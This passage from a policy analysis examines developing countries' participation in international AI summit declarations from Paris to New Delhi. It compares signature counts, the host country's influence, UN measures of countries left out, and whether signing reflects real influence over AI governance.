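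The groups above should be treated with caution because they were easy to define after the list came out, and anyone who already knows which countries signed can find ties between them and the host. Egypt and Ethiopia, for instance, fall outside the 14 but belong to BRICS with India, and six of the eight African newcomers are in the Commonwealth, as India is. With enough groups to choose from, every signatory can be linked to India, and the idea can no longer be proved wrong.

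The host effect does not account for all the growth from Paris to New Delhi. Without India and the 11 countries close to it, the New Delhi list would still have 23 developing countries, compared with 14 for Paris without India.

Governments' own interest in AI is a serious rival explanation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Six of the 13 signed in New Delhi, three times the rate of the other 41 African countries. A government with a strategy probably has officials who read such texts and a minister who wants to be seen at the summit. But Nigeria and Ghana also have strategies, and neither signed.

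India also kept the list open after the summit, and the four late signatories raised the developing countries' share slightly, from 36% to 39%. Wider invitations and softer wording must also have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated from the host effect using the lists, because India changed all of these at once.

By Okolo and Raji's count, 49 of the African Union's 55 members supported the declaration adopted in Kigali in April 2025. Another published list has 52 names. Either way, about nine in ten African governments supported a text written for Africa at a summit in Africa. By comparison, 13% had signed in Paris two months earlier, and 22% signed in New Delhi ten months later. African governments can evidently approve an AI declaration quickly when the subject and the host suit them.

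### The UN's count of countries left out

The best-known outside measure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). This group of experts took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many each country had joined. The seven were:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
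- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul ministers' statement (2024).

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 UN report, compared participation in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. The 118 included 48 of 54 African countries, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 44 of 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but only one of the 52 in the UN's two mainly European groups.

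The figure is consistent with the Advisory Body's other counts. Its eight categories, from seven initiatives down to none, add up to 193, and its regional figures add up to 118. The Advisory Body did not name the countries, but the membership of the seven initiatives shows which ones had joined. Six countries in Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and eight in Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) had joined at least one, which matches the numbers implied by the regional totals.

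India, Indonesia and the Philippines are the only others in the four regions. So 17 of the 105 developing countries were party to something, and the other 88 were not.

Twenty-four of the 88 have since signed the Paris or New Delhi declaration, as have Fiji, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Adding these two declarations to the original seven initiatives reduces the number of countries party to none from 118 to about 87, of which 64 are in the four regions.

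The change is real, but the comparison is slightly unfair because adding texts to the sample can lower the number of countries left out but never raise it. The count also gives a signature on the undemanding New Delhi text the same weight as membership in the group that drafted a binding treaty.

Later UN publications have overstated what the original figure shows. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) describes the 118 countries as missing from discussions of global AI governance "altogether". The Advisory Body had left UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions and every purely regional initiative out of its count, so a country could be among the 118 and still have taken part in several negotiations.

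UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter by the UN's trade and development body, repeats the count but mixes up the two Seoul texts. Its summary table describes the leaders' declaration, while the note under its chart names the ministers' statement. The mistake doesn't change the count of 118, because every country that signed the ministers' statement had also joined at least one of the other initiatives.

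Countries with a seat by right do not always participate either. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 on the members of its scientific panel on AI, 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 members had no recorded vote. Still, more governments took part in the vote than have signed any summit declaration.

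### Other counts from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers' counts are harder to use. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) gives 88 signatory nations for New Delhi, 75% of them from the Global South and 35% from the Global North. The percentages add up to 110%, and two of the 88 signatories were organisations rather than nations.

The 75% figure is probably wrong. Even a generous definition of the Global South, which adds China, Fiji, Singapore and the signatories from Central Asia, Iran and the Gulf, covers 42 of the 86 countries on the first list, or 49%. The narrower four-region definition gives 36%.

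*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the AI safety declarations and initiatives it classed as key. This strict measure excludes even countries that signed four of the five, and the result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Counting only countries that belong to every initiative in a set also tends to single out rich ones, as the UN's count of countries in all seven of its selected initiatives did.

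The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores what governments do at home rather than their participation in summits. Developed countries average 55 and developing countries 27. Developing countries accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a national framework covered one of the index's topics, so they are catching up in the number of policies. But 78% of their frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42% in developed countries.

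That resembles the summit record, where many more governments have joined texts that require little of them. It also suggests that New Delhi's long list reflects developments within national governments as well as India's own efforts.

### Has inclusion grown?

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, gives the most favourable account. It says in a policy brief that the New Delhi summit's "strength lay in its inclusivity" and that a wide range of people could put their views to leaders there. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also presents the summit as a showcase for the Global South's leadership, but leaves open whether the principles will ever become enforceable.

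Most of the figures support this view. Coverage of the four regions rose from 8% to 33%, population coverage without India rose from 28% to 50%, and about 31 countries have left the UN's category of countries party to nothing. These gains don't depend on the longer Paris list, and only part of them depends on India's neighbours.

The main evidence against the favourable account is that only two-thirds of the Paris signatories signed again. One would expect a higher share if being on a list meant that a government had gained a lasting place in the summits. Two in three developing countries did not sign even in New Delhi, which also counts against that account.

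### Has it grown only where little is decided?

Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, accepts that the New Delhi signatories were a more representative group but calls the commitments "operationally thin". It points out that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had produced one on sustainable AI and the first two summits had helped create safety institutes. Nolan similarly found that the week brought few binding commitments but a lot of investment.

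The contrast between types of text is the best numerical support for this view. Not counting Singapore, no developing country was among the ten that agreed to the Bletchley testing statement or the ten in the Seoul Declaration. At the same two summits, developing countries made up about 30% of the signatories of the wider texts. Their share was highest, at 39%, on the declaration that required the least of its signatories.

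Developing countries were absent from the small groups on frontier safety specifically, but they joined agreements where something was at stake. Eight signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had the strongest language on risk. Five of the ten countries behind the Paris charter on public-interest AI, which came with a fund, were developing countries.

Whether the summits decided little also depends on what a government needs. Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies who served on the UN's Advisory Body, argued at Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) that safety concerns for the Caribbean include dependence on foreign systems, missing data in Creole languages and unreliable power. On that view, a declaration about access is more central than a plan to test frontier models.

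Jam Kraprayoon, speaking on Southeast Asia at the same event, argued that the region should also be included in the testing. Criminal networks run large online scam operations from Myanmar and Cambodia, and AI could make them more effective. He said people who know how these networks operate should help design the tests of what models can do for these networks. Both countries signed in New Delhi, but the text they signed includes no such role.

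A 2025 paper by Velasco and colleagues proposes making the division official, with one track on governing advanced AI and another on AI in the public interest. Governments would qualify for the first track on criteria such as AI capability, expertise and jurisdiction over leading developers, and those that joined would choose the hosts and set that track's agenda. The host could invite a much wider group to the second track.

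They argue that participants in a meeting open to all find it hard to decide anything and may water down the results. They concede that a small group loses legitimacy and that a few powerful countries could dominate it. Under their criteria, India and perhaps Brazil would have a good claim to a place in the first track, but hardly any of the other 103 would. Total attendance could keep rising under this plan while the number of developing countries in the deciding group stayed near zero, which is the outcome that sceptics of the signature counts fear.

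### Do signatures measure diplomacy more than influence?

Okolo and Raji reject signing as a test of inclusion. They write that developing countries should play a large part in originating agreements, not just be asked to sign them "after they have been drafted." UNCTAD says more broadly that most developing countries have a great deal at stake in AI but limited influence over its direction. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that these countries bear the costs of complying with rules they hardly influenced.

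In April 2026, a month before it praised New Delhi, the South Centre told the UN in *Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that most countries of the Global South "remain largely unable to influence" how AI advances. The two positions are compatible, because a government can have more opportunities to speak without having more effect on what companies build.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the clearest evidence that countries can influence an agreement without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating it, according to Okolo and Raji, and by July 2025 none of them had signed. A count of signatures would miss their involvement in the first binding international treaty on AI. Argentina has signed none of the four summit declarations either, yet it probably had more say over the treaty's wording than most of the 35 developing-country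 signatories had over the New Delhi declaration's.

India's strong host effect supports the same conclusion. If close ties to the host raise a country's chance of signing from 17% to 79%, a signature is at least partly a sign of good relations. But African countries with AI strategies were three times as likely to sign as those without, so interest in AI seems to matter too. Most French-speaking countries did not sign in Paris, so a host's connections are not always enough.

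This makes one proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* look risky. The paper proposes regularly assessing countries' participation and linking the results to their international reputation, partly to discourage governments from withdrawing. If assessors relied on signature counts, a government could improve its score by endorsing whatever the next host proposed, while a country that spent two years negotiating a treaty and then declined to sign it would score lower.

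A better measure of inclusion would use the degrees of involvement that Velasco and colleagues describe, which range from attending and observing, through contributing to discussions and negotiating, to drafting. The lists record only whether a government signed the result, and there is almost no documentation of developing countries' part in the drafting.
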